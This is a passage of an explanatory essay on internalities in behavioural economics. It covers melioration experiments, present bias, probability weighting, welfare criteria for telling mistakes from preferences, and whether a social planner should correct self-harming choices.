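# Internalities: should a social planner correct people's self-harming choices through education or nudges?

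## What is an internality?

An internality is a cost or benefit to the person making a choice that the person fails to take into account. The term is modelled on "externality", which economists use for a cost or benefit to other people. A factory owner whose coal smoke makes the neighbours ill burns more coal than he would if he had to pay for their illness. Similarly, a smoker who gives no thought to his own risk of lung disease smokes more than he would if he considered it. The overlooked effect can also be a benefit, as when someone exercises too little because they notice that exercise is tiring but forget that it lowers the risk of heart disease.

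An internality is the part of a harm to oneself that a person overlooks when making a choice. Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $8 and does $5 worth of damage to the smoker's later health, for a total of $13. Anna would pay up to $11 for the pleasure of smoking it and never thinks about her health. She buys the pack because $11 is more than $8, and ends up $2 worse off. Ben would pay up to $14 for the same pleasure. He takes all of the damage into account, buys the pack, and ends up $1 better off. The two purchases look identical to an onlooker and do the same harm, but only Anna's involves an internality. It is worth $5 because she ignores all of the damage. If she counted $2 of it, the internality would be worth $3.

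The policy argument for correcting internalities is almost the same as the one for externalities. The economist Glen Whitman, a critic of the idea, traces it in *Against the New Paternalism* (2006) to A. C. Pigou's analysis of pollution. People who do not bear all the harm from an activity do too much of it, the excess is wasteful, and a suitable tax removes it. Whitman cites Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, who applied this reasoning to cigarettes and calculated that smokers' harm to themselves justified a tax of about $1 a pack or more. An awkward difference is that the size of an internality depends entirely on what the buyer already took into account. A tax on factory soot can be set without knowing the owner's thoughts, because the soot harms the neighbours regardless of them.

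### The money machine

The word "internality" is usually traced to *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993), which reports a set of laboratory experiments. Two of the experimenters, Herrnstein and Prelec, use "melioration" to mean always choosing whichever option has the higher payoff at the moment, without regard to how today's choices change tomorrow's payoffs. The 1993 paper describes this as a "within-person externality, or 'internality'". Herrnstein and Prelec had already proposed a theory of the behaviour in *Melioration* (1991), which argued that choices spread out over time can be predictably bad by the person's own standards.

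Their first illustration is a diner who gets caviar and hamburger free and eats nothing else. Caviar palls if one eats it often; hamburger does not. Write U₁ for the diner's enjoyment in the first period and U₂ for enjoyment in the second, and let C₁ be the amount of caviar in the first period. An extra spoonful of caviar now is worth

∂U₁/∂C₁ + μ · ∂U₂/∂C₁

to the diner at the moment of choosing. The first term is the pleasure of the spoonful. The second is its effect on later pleasure, which is negative. A diner with μ = 1 counts that effect in full and rations the caviar. With μ = 0 the diner leaves it out, and keeps eating caviar until it tastes no better than hamburger, at which point the thing that made caviar special has gone. Values in between describe partial neglect. The same paper has a grimmer case, the workaholic, whose long hours spoil life at home. The worse home becomes, the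 more attractive the office looks by comparison, so the damage feeds the habit that caused it.

To see how people behave when such an effect is present, Herrnstein and colleagues put volunteers in front of a computerised "money machine" with two coin hoppers, left and right. Each press of a key released a coin, which the volunteer kept. In one version every coin was worth one cent, but the time it took to fall varied. Let r be the share of right-hand choices among the last ten. A coin from the right took 4r + 2 seconds and a coin from the left took 4r + 4. The right hopper was always two seconds quicker, but each press on the right raised r and slowed both hoppers. Over the 900 seconds of paid play, someone who always pressed right would wait six seconds per coin and collect 150 coins, while someone who always pressed left would wait four seconds per coin and collect 225. The instructions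 did not explain how the delays were determined.

The average volunteer chose the right hopper almost 80 percent of the time in the second half of paid play. In an earlier experiment with the same design, none of the 17 subjects found the best strategy, and more than 40 percent picked the quicker key at least 90 percent of the time.

Other versions of the machine suggest why. When choices affected the value of the coins, shown as a number on the screen, instead of the delay, the average share of bad choices fell to roughly 30 percent. In a separate set-up, volunteers scored 0.81 when payoffs depended on their last six choices and 0.67 when they depended on the last twenty, on an index where 1 is perfect maximisation. People seem to neglect an effect more when it works slowly and is hard to see, which suggests that they fail to work out what is going on. Impatience may also play a part. To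 test for it, the experimenters ran sessions in which each falling coin was a loss, so that preferring the quick coin would make people lose more slowly. Volunteers did slightly better in these sessions, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), so this is weak evidence for impatience.

The last experiment is the most relevant to whether telling people about internalities can cure them. Three groups of twelve played the delay version. By the final third of play, the group with no hint was making 86 percent of its choices from the quicker-looking hopper. The figure was 73 percent for the group given a vague hint that repeated choices might change the speed of payoff, and 40 percent for the group told outright which hopper would, with repeated use, speed up both. Even in this last group, only three of the twelve people came close to the best strategy, and two went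 on meliorating. Several volunteers who had chosen badly could state a sensible rule afterward. Others said that they had not quite believed the instructions, or that the coins in front of them seemed to contradict them. The groups were tiny and played for only fifteen minutes, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but plain, correct information roughly halved the error without removing it.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

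With the money machine, the right answer is clear because more coins are better than fewer. Outside the laboratory there is no such score, so to call a choice a mistake we need a measure of how it turned out that is separate from the choice itself.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) supplied the vocabulary that most later work uses. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which economists infer from the person's choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain the outcome brings, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. The paper gives the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and they have the same decision utility for him even though their experienced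 utilities are very different.

People with normal memories can make similar errors. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. Yet when told they had to repeat one of the two, 69 percent of the 32 volunteers chose the longer one, as did 65 percent of 37 new people in a second run. They did so because they compared their memories of the trials, and the memory of a short unpleasant episode follows the average of its worst and last moments and hardly depends on how long it lasted.

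The paper proposes measuring the total experienced utility of a whole episode by adding up the feeling of every moment, giving each moment the same weight whenever it occurs. On a graph, this total is the area under the curve of feeling over time. The paper suggests that the total can be read as the quantity a benevolent social planner would want to maximise, but only if somebody first makes a separate value judgement that feelings are what counts for the outcome in question. Later writers often drop this condition.

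Economists now tend to use "experienced utility" more loosely, to mean how well a choice turns out for the person, whether in pleasure, health or money. In this sense, an internality is the difference between decision utility and experienced utility. Anna's decision utility from the cigarettes is $11 − $8 = $3 and her experienced utility is $11 − $8 − $5 = −$2, so the internality is $5.

### Present bias

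One common source of such gaps is a special weight on the immediate present. Economists usually write it like this. Let u be a person's enjoyment or discomfort in a given period. Standing in period t, the person values the whole stream at

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The factor δ, a little below 1, represents ordinary patience and shrinks the weight on each further period by the same proportion. The factor β applies once, to everything after the present. A person with β below 1 has present bias, while β = 1 gives the standard model of discounting. E. S. Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), used it for conflicts within a single person.

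The conflict arises because β cancels out when both options lie in the future, but not when one of them is immediate. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. Suppose β = 0.8 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. On February 1 both dates lie in the future, so the job weighs 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 on the earlier date and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on the later one, and the person plans to do it on April 1. When April 1 arrives, the seven hours are immediate and weigh a full 7, against 6.4 for waiting, so the person puts the job off and works an extra hour. Any β below 7/8 gives the same reversal. The internality is the 1.6 of the eight later hours that the person ignores when postponing.

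Ordinary impatience, in which people discount the future at a constant rate, cannot explain why they discount noticeably over a day or a week, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show in a later survey, *Present Bias*. Suppose someone cares 1 percent less about tomorrow than about today, and keeps discounting at that rate. After a year the weight is 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026, so this person would care nearly forty times as much about today as about the same day next year, which nobody does. People who discount noticeably over such short periods must therefore give extra weight to the present in particular.

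The survey also warns against the most popular illustration of present bias. Whitman, like many writers, describes people who prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, yet take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. But present bias concerns when people enjoy or suffer things, not when they receive money. Anyone with some savings or room to borrow can choose the larger sum and spend the money before it arrives. Hours of unpleasant work are a better test, since people cannot borrow against them.

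How much harm present bias does depends on whether people foresee it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who do "sophisticated" and those who don't "naive". A naive person can put off a tedious task every day, sincerely believing she will do it tomorrow, so even a very small bias can lead to a large loss. Sophisticated people may limit their own future choices to guard against their bias. Laibson suggests that assets that are hard to cash in, such as houses and pensions, partly serve this purpose, though people have other reasons for holding them. But foresight doesn't always help. When the pleasure comes first and the harm later, a sophisticated person may reason that she will give in eventually, so she might as well give in now.

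O'Donoghue and Rabin favour using the same formula with β set to 1 as the benchmark for welfare, which means siding with the February plan. They admit that economists have not agreed on this, and deciding whether the February plan has a better claim than the April choice requires a way to tell a mistake from a preference. Only β is a candidate for correction, since δ is just how patient the person is. But *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) reports that data on choices tend to pin down the product βδ well and the two separate numbers much less precisely. A reversal also does not prove that β is below 1. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), people whose discount factor varies at random produce the same reversals.

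### Misjudged risk

The second source of internalities has to do with chance. The standard way to value a gamble is expected utility: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. For outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Many people do not value gambles this way. John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, which dates from 1982, keeps the utilities and bends the probabilities. It ranks the outcomes from best to worst and passes the probabilities through a weighting function T, with T(0) = 0 and T(1) = 1. The best outcome gets the weight T(p₁), the second best gets T(p₁ + p₂) − T(p₁), and so on down, so that the weights always add up to 1. For a gamble with only two outcomes, x with probability p and a worse outcome y otherwise, this comes to

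RDU = T(p)u(x) + (1 − T(p))u(y)

When T is a straight line, T(p) = p and the result is expected utility again. The usual curved version comes from Drazen Prelec, one of the four researchers behind the money machine:

T(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

At α = 1 this is the straight line. When α is below 1, the curve is shaped like an inverted S. It lies above the line for small probabilities, crosses it at about 0.37 whatever the value of α, and lies below it after that. With α = 0.5, a fairly strong distortion, a 1 percent chance counts as 11.7 percent, an even chance as 43 percent, and a 99 percent chance as 90 percent.

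Suppose a lottery ticket pays $100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and the sums are small enough to treat utility as equal to dollars. The ticket is worth 0.01 × $100 = $1 under expected utility and 0.117 × $100 = $11.70 under rank-dependent utility with α = 0.5. At a price of $5, an expected-utility buyer would not buy it, but a rank-dependent buyer would, losing $4 on average. The same probability-weighting curve also makes people pay too much for certainty. Raising a 99 percent chance of $100 to a sure thing is worth $1 under expected utility and about $9.50 under rank-dependent utility, so the same person may buy both lottery tickets and overpriced insurance.

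*Betting Under Common Beliefs* (Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) calls the curved weighting function an "internality" and treats its curvature as a measure of how far decision utility has drifted from experienced utility. This stretches the word a little, because a person who weights probabilities this way believes the same probabilities as everyone else and ignores no consequence. But the 1993 definition also covers consequences that a person underweighs, and the ticket buyer underweighs losing the $5, which has a probability of 99 percent but gets a weight of about 88 percent. The larger assumption is that expected utility at the true probabilities is the right measure of how well a gamble turns out. Researchers dispute whether weighting probabilities is a mistake at all, and the case looks harder than that of present bias. The person who postponed the job in April had an earlier plan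 to compare the choice with, while the lottery buyer may have none and may keep buying the same ticket every week without regret.

### The planner and the instruments

Economists often judge policies by asking what a social planner would do. The planner is an imagined policymaker who picks, from the policies available, the one that gives the highest social welfare, taking everyone's well-being together. A planner of the standard kind taxes the factory's soot and leaves the smoker alone, provided nobody else breathes the smoke. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, trace this restraint to three premises:

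1. Each person is the best judge of his or her own well-being.
2. A single, coherent and stable set of preferences lies behind those judgements.
3. People choose in line with their preferences.

If all three hold, whatever a person picks is the best option open to them. A ban can only take that option away, and a tax can only push them towards something they like less. All three hold for Ben, who already counts the damage from smoking, and a $5 tax would stop him buying a pack that leaves him better off.

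Present bias casts doubt on the second premise, since a person's preferences in February conflict with those in April. Probability weighting, if it is an error, casts doubt on the first. Either gives the planner a possible reason to intervene even when no third party is harmed. Intervening for the chooser's own good is paternalism. Its modern defenders say they want only to help people reach their own goals, a position that Whitman parodies as "You know what's best for you, and we'll make you do it." The debate continues, but by 2018 Britain, the United States, Australia and Singapore all had official teams applying findings from psychology to policy, as Bernheim and Taubinsky note.

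The planner has six main instruments to choose from:

- A mandate requires or forbids a choice outright, as a compulsory retirement savings scheme does.
- A corrective tax adds the overlooked cost to the price, so that Anna would pay $13 for her cigarettes and stop buying them.
- A default settles what happens to people who do nothing, as when an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out.
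- An informational nudge puts a fact in front of people when they choose, such as a graphic warning on a cigarette packet, and leaves the price and the options as they were.
- A boost gives people a lasting skill for making their own decisions, such as the habit of turning "1 percent" into "one ticket in a hundred".
- A course of education teaches a subject such as probability or compound interest over hours or weeks, and uses up teachers' pay and students' time.

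Defaults and informational nudges are both nudges in the ordinary sense: they change how options are presented, forbid nothing and leave prices almost unchanged. Authors disagree about where information stops and education starts. Bernheim and Taubinsky discuss nudges, information and warning labels alongside taxes on goods, but treat financial education separately, among policies on saving. Beissner and colleagues describe a planner who "nudges" people through costly statistical or financial education, which in their model straightens the weighting function and is paid for out of the economy's total resources. They presumably used the word because a course, like a label, leaves people free to choose. But calling both nudges obscures a difference that matters when adding up gains and losses, because a warning label is cheap to print and takes a moment to read, while a course in probability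 takes hours from every student, including those who already judged risks well.

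## How can a planner tell a mistake from a preference?

Economists have traditionally treated people's choices as the only evidence of what is good for them. This approach, called revealed preference, leaves no room for mistakes. A planner who thinks that Anna's pack of cigarettes leaves her $2 worse off needs a different welfare criterion, or rule for judging whether someone is better off.

If we define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences, we fall into what Bernheim and Taubinsky call a circularity trap. We identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, but we can only learn the true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes. Fitting a mathematical model to the choices doesn't solve this problem. Most economists who use the present-bias formula treat β, the extra discount on everything after the present, as the error. But someone could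 equally hold that people are happiest living in the moment and think too much when they plan ahead, which would make the plan the error. Both readings fit the same choices, so we can't decide between them by collecting more data on choices.

Inconsistent choices need explaining, but they don't show which choice is right. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and stated their selling price, while others chose between the mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with a mug or with cash, yet the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether the sellers valued it too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

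### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a criterion that lives with such conflicts instead of resolving them. They describe each choice situation by two things: the set X of available options and a condition d, which later writers usually call a frame. A frame is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the planner regards as irrelevant to welfare, such as the order of dishes on a menu or the time of day at which someone orders lunch. Write C(X, d) for what the person chooses from X in frame d, and G for all the choice situations that the planner accepts as evidence. Then x is better than y, written x P* y, if

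y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G in which both x and y are available.

Under this rule, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a student values the mug at $3.12 in one frame and $7.12 in the other. In both frames she would take the mug over $3 and $8 over the mug, so the rule ranks those pairs. It does not rank the mug against $5, because she picks the mug in one frame and the money in the other. The planner can say only that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her.

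The rule's rankings cannot form a cycle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. A person offered all three could not choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But people faced with a menu choose something, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that, of all the criteria that never overrule a choice in G, this one ranks the most pairs. When a person's choices are all consistent, it produces the same rankings as revealed preference.

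The answer depends largely on which features of a situation count as part of the option and which count as part of the frame. If the planner treated every feature as part of the option, "cake ordered at noon" and "cake ordered at four" would be different goods. Each good would appear in only one situation, so choices would give the planner no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if the planner made the decision instead. A red car would still be red, so colour is part of the option, but when the person makes up her mind is a feature of her act of choosing, so it is part of the frame.

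With present bias, the frame is the date of the decision. Suppose someone with β = 0.8 must do the unpleasant job, which takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. If she decides in February, she prefers the later date only if it involves fewer than seven hours. If she decides on April 1, she weighs seven immediate hours against 0.8 times the later hours, so she prefers the later date if it involves fewer than 7 ÷ 0.8 = 8.75 hours. The rule therefore ranks April 1 above April 15 only when the later job would take more than 8.75 hours, and below it only when the later job would take less than seven. At eight hours, the rule ranks neither date above the other.

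In an example from Bernheim and Taubinsky, Norma thinks before lunchtime that a salad is as good as a pizza plus 74 cents, but at lunchtime she thinks a pizza is as good as a salad plus 49 cents. Replacing her pizza with a salad therefore changes her welfare by between −$0.49 and +$0.74. A planner who accepts both judgements cannot tell whether the change helps her, but does know that she would be better off with a salad and 50 cents than with the pizza.

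The range can become very wide when decisions unfold over many days. Suppose that β = 0.95 from one day to the next, that δ = 1, and that a woman can have 1 unit of enjoyment today or 100 units in a year. In a single choice she would wait, since 0.95 × 100 is more than 1. Now suppose that each day she can instead take a smaller amount immediately, just large enough to tempt her. On the day before the 100 units arrive, she would accept anything above 95. Foreseeing this, she would accept anything above 0.95 × 95, or about 90, the day before that. By the same reasoning, repeated back through the year, she would accept anything above 100 × 0.95³⁶⁵ today, which is less than a millionth of a unit. Since one way of arranging the decision leads her to take the 1 unit today, the 100 units are not better by the rule.

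Bernheim and Rangel prove the general result. If consuming nothing has a utility of zero, a plan that gives c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on is better than a plan that gives k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on only if

u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + … > u(k₁) + β[δu(k₂) + δ²u(k₃) + …]

The factor β shrinks the first plan again in every period, but shrinks the second only once. This makes little difference over a few days, but over decades it makes almost every pair of plans incomparable. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the unrefined rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

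A more basic problem for a planner who wants to correct internalities is that, if G includes every choice a person makes, the rule never ranks what the person picks below another option on the same menu. As long as Anna's purchase of cigarettes counts as evidence, the planner can't use the rule to call it a mistake.

### Discarding misunderstood choices

The planner can get further by showing that some choices rest on a misunderstanding and removing them from G. Bernheim and Taubinsky call a choice a mistake if it meets two conditions. First, the person would choose differently under a different frame or menu. Second, the original choice relies on a view of the options or their consequences that contradicts the information the person had, while the other choice does not. Neither condition mentions true preferences, so the definition is not circular.

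Suppose Anna would pay $11 for a pack of cigarettes when she doesn't think about her health and $6 when she takes all the damage into account. If the planner counts both choices as evidence of her welfare, buying a pack at $8 leaves her somewhere between $3 better off and $2 worse off. If the planner can show that she didn't understand what smoking does to her, only the second choice counts, and buying the pack leaves her $2 worse off.

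Bernheim and Rangel give the example of an American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road and is hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody would conclude that he wanted to be hit. To learn how he values his safety, we look at what he does when he notices the traffic. Less obvious cases require evidence from outside the choice, such as a test of whether people know the relevant facts, research on what they notice and remember, or their later admission that they overlooked something. Consistent choices are not enough to rule out a mistake, because a man who likes oranges best and apples least, but always mistakes apples for oranges, will consistently choose apples.

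For present bias, Bernheim and Taubinsky say the literature has little general evidence that people misunderstand their options when they choose in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so an addict who sees a familiar cue expects too much from the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made in the presence of such cues. But this argument about addiction doesn't extend to Norma, who knows what pizza tastes like and what it does to her. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that some economists side with the long-run plan out of "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their own values on everyone else.

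Asking Norma which of her two judgements should prevail doesn't settle the matter either, because she would have to answer before lunch, when she favours salad. Bernheim and Rangel show that if the planner ignores decisions people make in stages and counts only those they make once and for all, the best way to spread spending over a lifetime is the one the person prefers at the outset. But the reason for ignoring the staged decisions is that they don't reflect a single coherent point of view, not that the person misunderstood anything.

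### Pharmacists and headache pills

Researchers can rarely watch the same person choose both with and without a proper understanding of the product, but they can compare ordinary buyers with experts. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) does this for headache pills. In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold a hundred tablets of Bayer aspirin on its website for $6.29, and a hundred tablets of its own aspirin, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, for $1.99. Some people may pay the extra $4.30 because they wrongly believe that Bayer works better, while others may know that the pills are equivalent and still find the familiar brand reassuring.

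The comparison with experts is meant to separate these explanations. Let Δp be the extra price of the brand, Δv the extra value a shopper thinks it has, and Δw the extra value it really has for that shopper, including any reassurance. The shopper buys the brand if Δv is at least Δp. Buying it is a mistake if Δw is less than Δp, and the mistake costs the shopper Δp − Δw. Someone who thinks Bayer is worth $5 more will pay the extra $4.30, but if the only real extra value is $1 worth of reassurance, the mistake costs $3.30. Because Δw can't be observed the way prices can, Bronnenberg and colleagues infer it from the behaviour of experts, assuming that the brand is really worth the same to experts as to everyone else.

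The data came from a panel of American households that scanned the barcodes of their shopping between 2004 and 2011. The researchers also surveyed panel members about their occupations and the active ingredients of five headache brands. The average respondent identified 59 percent of the ingredients, and pharmacists identified 89 percent. Pharmacists bought the national brand 9 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the average shopper. The 9 percent may overstate pharmacists' preference for the national brand, since shops sometimes run out of store-brand pills and other household members sometimes do the shopping. Among pharmacists who lived alone, the figure was 5 percent, though the sample had only 22 of them.

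Pharmacists might differ from other people in ways unrelated to knowledge, so the researchers compared shoppers in the same chain, area and quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand. General education doesn't seem to be the reason, because nurses bought more store-brand pills than lawyers, who have more schooling. Free samples at work don't seem to be the reason either, because occupation also had a sizable effect among people who were not currently employed. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and believed store brands were just as safe, occupation made little further difference.

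By this method, buying a national brand isn't always a mistake. Chefs bought store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda 77 percent of the time, against 60 percent for the average shopper. But across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only about 2 percent on average. Where even experts pay for the brand, the researchers have little reason to think other people are making a mistake.

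Bronnenberg and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that if everyone chose headache pills the way pharmacists and physicians do, and prices stayed the same, consumers would gain the equivalent of 4 percent of their spending on the pills. On yearly sales of $2.88 billion, this comes to about $115 million. The estimate leaves out placebo effects. If believing that Bayer works better makes it relieve headaches better, correcting that belief could leave people worse off.

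The assumption that experts and others have the same tastes is plausible for aspirin. The researchers argue that physicians would, if anything, care more than others about the quality of medicine, which would push them towards brand-name aspirin. The assumption is harder to defend when the choice involves a trade-off between pleasure and health. A nutritionist may avoid cake because she knows more about it, but she may also have become a nutritionist because she cares more about her health than most people do. Experts can also make mistakes of their own. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that medical training might encourage hypochondria. These doubts matter for policy because economists have applied the same method to sugary drinks, where the estimated mistake helps determine the size of a tax.

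### Asking people how they feel

A planner can also ask people how happy or satisfied they are and treat the answers as a measure of experienced utility. This can reveal mistakes that are not apparent from people's choices. For example, the economists Stutzer and Frey used such answers to study whether people choose homes far from work because they misjudge how they will feel about a long commute.

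Such answers can also help when people care about the act of choosing. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine that Norma must divide some money between herself and a friend. She splits it equally because she would hate to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she secretly wishes somebody else would give her all the money. Her choices cannot reveal this wish, because she is responsible for the result whenever she chooses. Asking her how she feels after each outcome might reveal it.

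But the answers are difficult to interpret. Someone rating her life from 1 to 7 has to decide what the numbers mean, and may use 4 for whatever is normal for her. If she moves to a better job, gets used to it, and goes back to answering 4, her happiness may have returned to its old level or her idea of normal may have risen. According to Bernheim and Taubinsky, even ideal data could not show which had happened. People also interpret "happy" and "satisfied" differently, answer hastily, and may misreport their feelings to look good. Infante and colleagues cite evidence that people give more weight to whichever part of life they are thinking about, so their answers can depend on framing, as choices do.

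People care about some things that never affect their feelings. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a vegan who fries her vegetables in olive oil. She would enjoy them more in butter, and she is so forgetful that she would never remember using it. A planner who went by her feelings alone would switch her to butter, against her firm and well-informed wishes.

Gambles are especially hard to evaluate from self-reported happiness. A person who buys a lottery ticket experiences winning or losing, but never the probabilities, so her feelings afterwards cannot show whether the ticket was worth its price. A researcher could calculate an expected utility by averaging the happiness of all the winners and losers, but this assumes that averaging is the right way to value a risk, which the self-reports cannot establish. Self-reports are therefore more useful for correcting a forecast, such as how a commute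 will feel, than for deciding how people ought to weigh probabilities.

### A planner who is unsure

When the evidence leaves a range, the planner still has to do something. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, treat the problem as one of uncertainty. They assume that a person's choices are consistent within each frame, and that in one frame the choices show what is really best for the person. The planner doesn't know which frame this is. If the planner gives each frame θ a weight ψ(θ) for how likely it is to be the right one, the value of an outcome x is

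W(x) = Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ)

where u(x, θ) is how good x is according to the person's choices in frame θ. Economists use the same formula to add up the welfare of different people. Here the "people" are one person's conflicting points of view.

In the example of Norma's lunch, let p be the probability that her judgement before lunch is right. The expected gain from replacing her pizza with a salad is 0.74p − 0.49(1 − p) dollars, which is positive if p is above about 0.4. A planner who thinks the two judgements equally likely to be right would expect her to gain about 12 cents and would favour the salad. This calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Norma in both frames and that she is equally well off with the pizza in both. Naik and Reck discuss when such assumptions are reasonable and conclude that comparing frames is about as hard as comparing people.

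A cautious planner may want more than a positive average. The planner may dislike policies whose value varies a lot between frames, as a cautious investor dislikes risky shares. A cautious planner who cannot settle on a single probability may also judge each policy by whichever reasonable value of p makes it look worst. If any value from 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable, the worst case for the salad is 0.3, which gives an expected loss of about 12 cents, so the planner leaves Norma with her pizza.

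Caution can justify a higher corrective tax. When a planner doesn't know how much harm buyers overlook, Naik and Reck find that caution shifts the tax from the average estimate towards the estimate in the worst case for welfare. If the worst case is that smokers ignore a great deal of damage, the tax goes up. Caution also affects pension defaults. An employer could set an extreme default that hardly anyone would want, to push staff into making an active choice. This imposes a burden on nearly everyone if opting out is really burdensome, though it can look attractive if staff are reluctant to opt out only because of a bias. Naik and Reck find that the safer default is the option a person would choose if opting out were no burden.

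They also offer a different argument for favoring the February plan over the April choice. In a modified version of the present-bias model, a planner who gives equal weight to the person's point of view at every moment adopts the long-run view, whether or not present bias is an error. The disagreement is then about the weights, and the case for equal weights is a moral one about fairness between a person's present and future selves. Bernheim and Taubinsky had already doubted that anyone could find an objective way to assign probabilities of error. Naik and Reck's cautious planner needs only a set of reasonable probabilities, but someone still has to decide which ones are reasonable.

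### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object to what they call preference purification, the attempt to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. They argue that it treats a person as an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences through inattention, weak will and poor arithmetic. Purification is supposed to remove the distortions and recover what the inner agent wants. But there is no psychological reason to think that such an agent exists. Psychologists have to explain consistent choices just as much as inconsistent ones, and cannot assume that consistency is what remains when the errors are gone.

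Their main argument uses a thought experiment. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocates of nudges, describe a cafeteria in which customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Joe, one of these customers, takes the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is there. The thought experiment compares him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a computer and the willpower of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and what it would do to his health. Would he choose the same food however the counter was arranged?

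Joe might still choose inconsistently between cake and fruit even if he made no errors of reasoning. Knowing everything about the cake's pleasures and the fruit's benefits wouldn't tell him how much pleasure is worth how much health. If his reasons leave that question open, he can follow his pull towards whatever is in front of him without breaking any rule of logic. If his choices would stay inconsistent without those errors, there is no hidden preference for the cafeteria manager to discover.

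One possible reply is that the inner agent is simply the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists often distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues answer that reflective thinking evolved later, as an addition to the automatic kind, and may help with difficult problems without being able to produce a full set of preferences on its own. *The econ within or the econ above* offers another defence, distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On this view, purified preferences need only be coherent, which removes the need to suppose that a perfect reasoner is at work inside the person. But Joe could become coherent by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit, so coherence alone would not tell the manager which to put at the front.

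Bernheim answers objections of this kind by doing without true preferences, an approach he and Taubinsky restate. He distinguishes direct judgements, about things people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about how to get them. Indirect judgements can be wrong, as when Anna misunderstands what cigarettes will do to her. But when an outsider disagrees with a direct judgement, the two have different ideas of a good life, and the planner should defer to the person whose life it is. Bernheim accepts that people may work out what they want only when they have to choose, and that their direct judgements may vary with the circumstances. If Joe understands what he is eating and still takes whichever food is at the front, his choices under both arrangements count, and the planner is left with a range of answers about what is best for him.

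This reply largely succeeds. Infante and colleagues agree that the Bernheim–Rangel rule ranks options only where a person's remaining choices agree, but they call the basic rule "rather unhelpful". They have a point, since it cannot rank a salad against a pizza. But the rule gives only a range for Norma because her judgements conflict, and a criterion that gave a single answer would have to base it on something other than her choices. Bernheim's version still relies on the planner to decide what counts as a frame. Joe may see "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different things, and Bernheim and Taubinsky concede that only evidence from outside his choices can justify treating them as the same.

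The objection is a bigger problem for Naik and Reck, who assume that one frame shows what is best for the person. If Joe has no underlying preference between cake and fruit, no frame can reveal it, so the weights cannot be the probabilities that each frame does. They can still express how much the planner thinks each of Joe's points of view should count. Naik and Reck's formulas work equally well with weights of this kind, but the planner is then making a value judgement and should defend it as one. Sugden prefers to avoid such judgements by assessing policies by the opportunities they give people.

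The objection applies least to mistakes about facts. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it picks a more expensive tariff for the same electricity, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Volunteers who kept pressing the wrong key on the money machine made a similar mistake, as do shoppers who pay triple for aspirin because they think it contains a better drug. In such cases the planner needs only good evidence that people misunderstood their options and would otherwise choose differently, not a theory of an inner agent. Present bias outside addiction rarely meets this standard, so a planner who taxes cake to help people like Norma is favoring one of their conflicting preferences over another. The test for a lottery ticket is whether the buyer would still want it if she properly understood the odds.

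## Is departing from expected utility a mistake?

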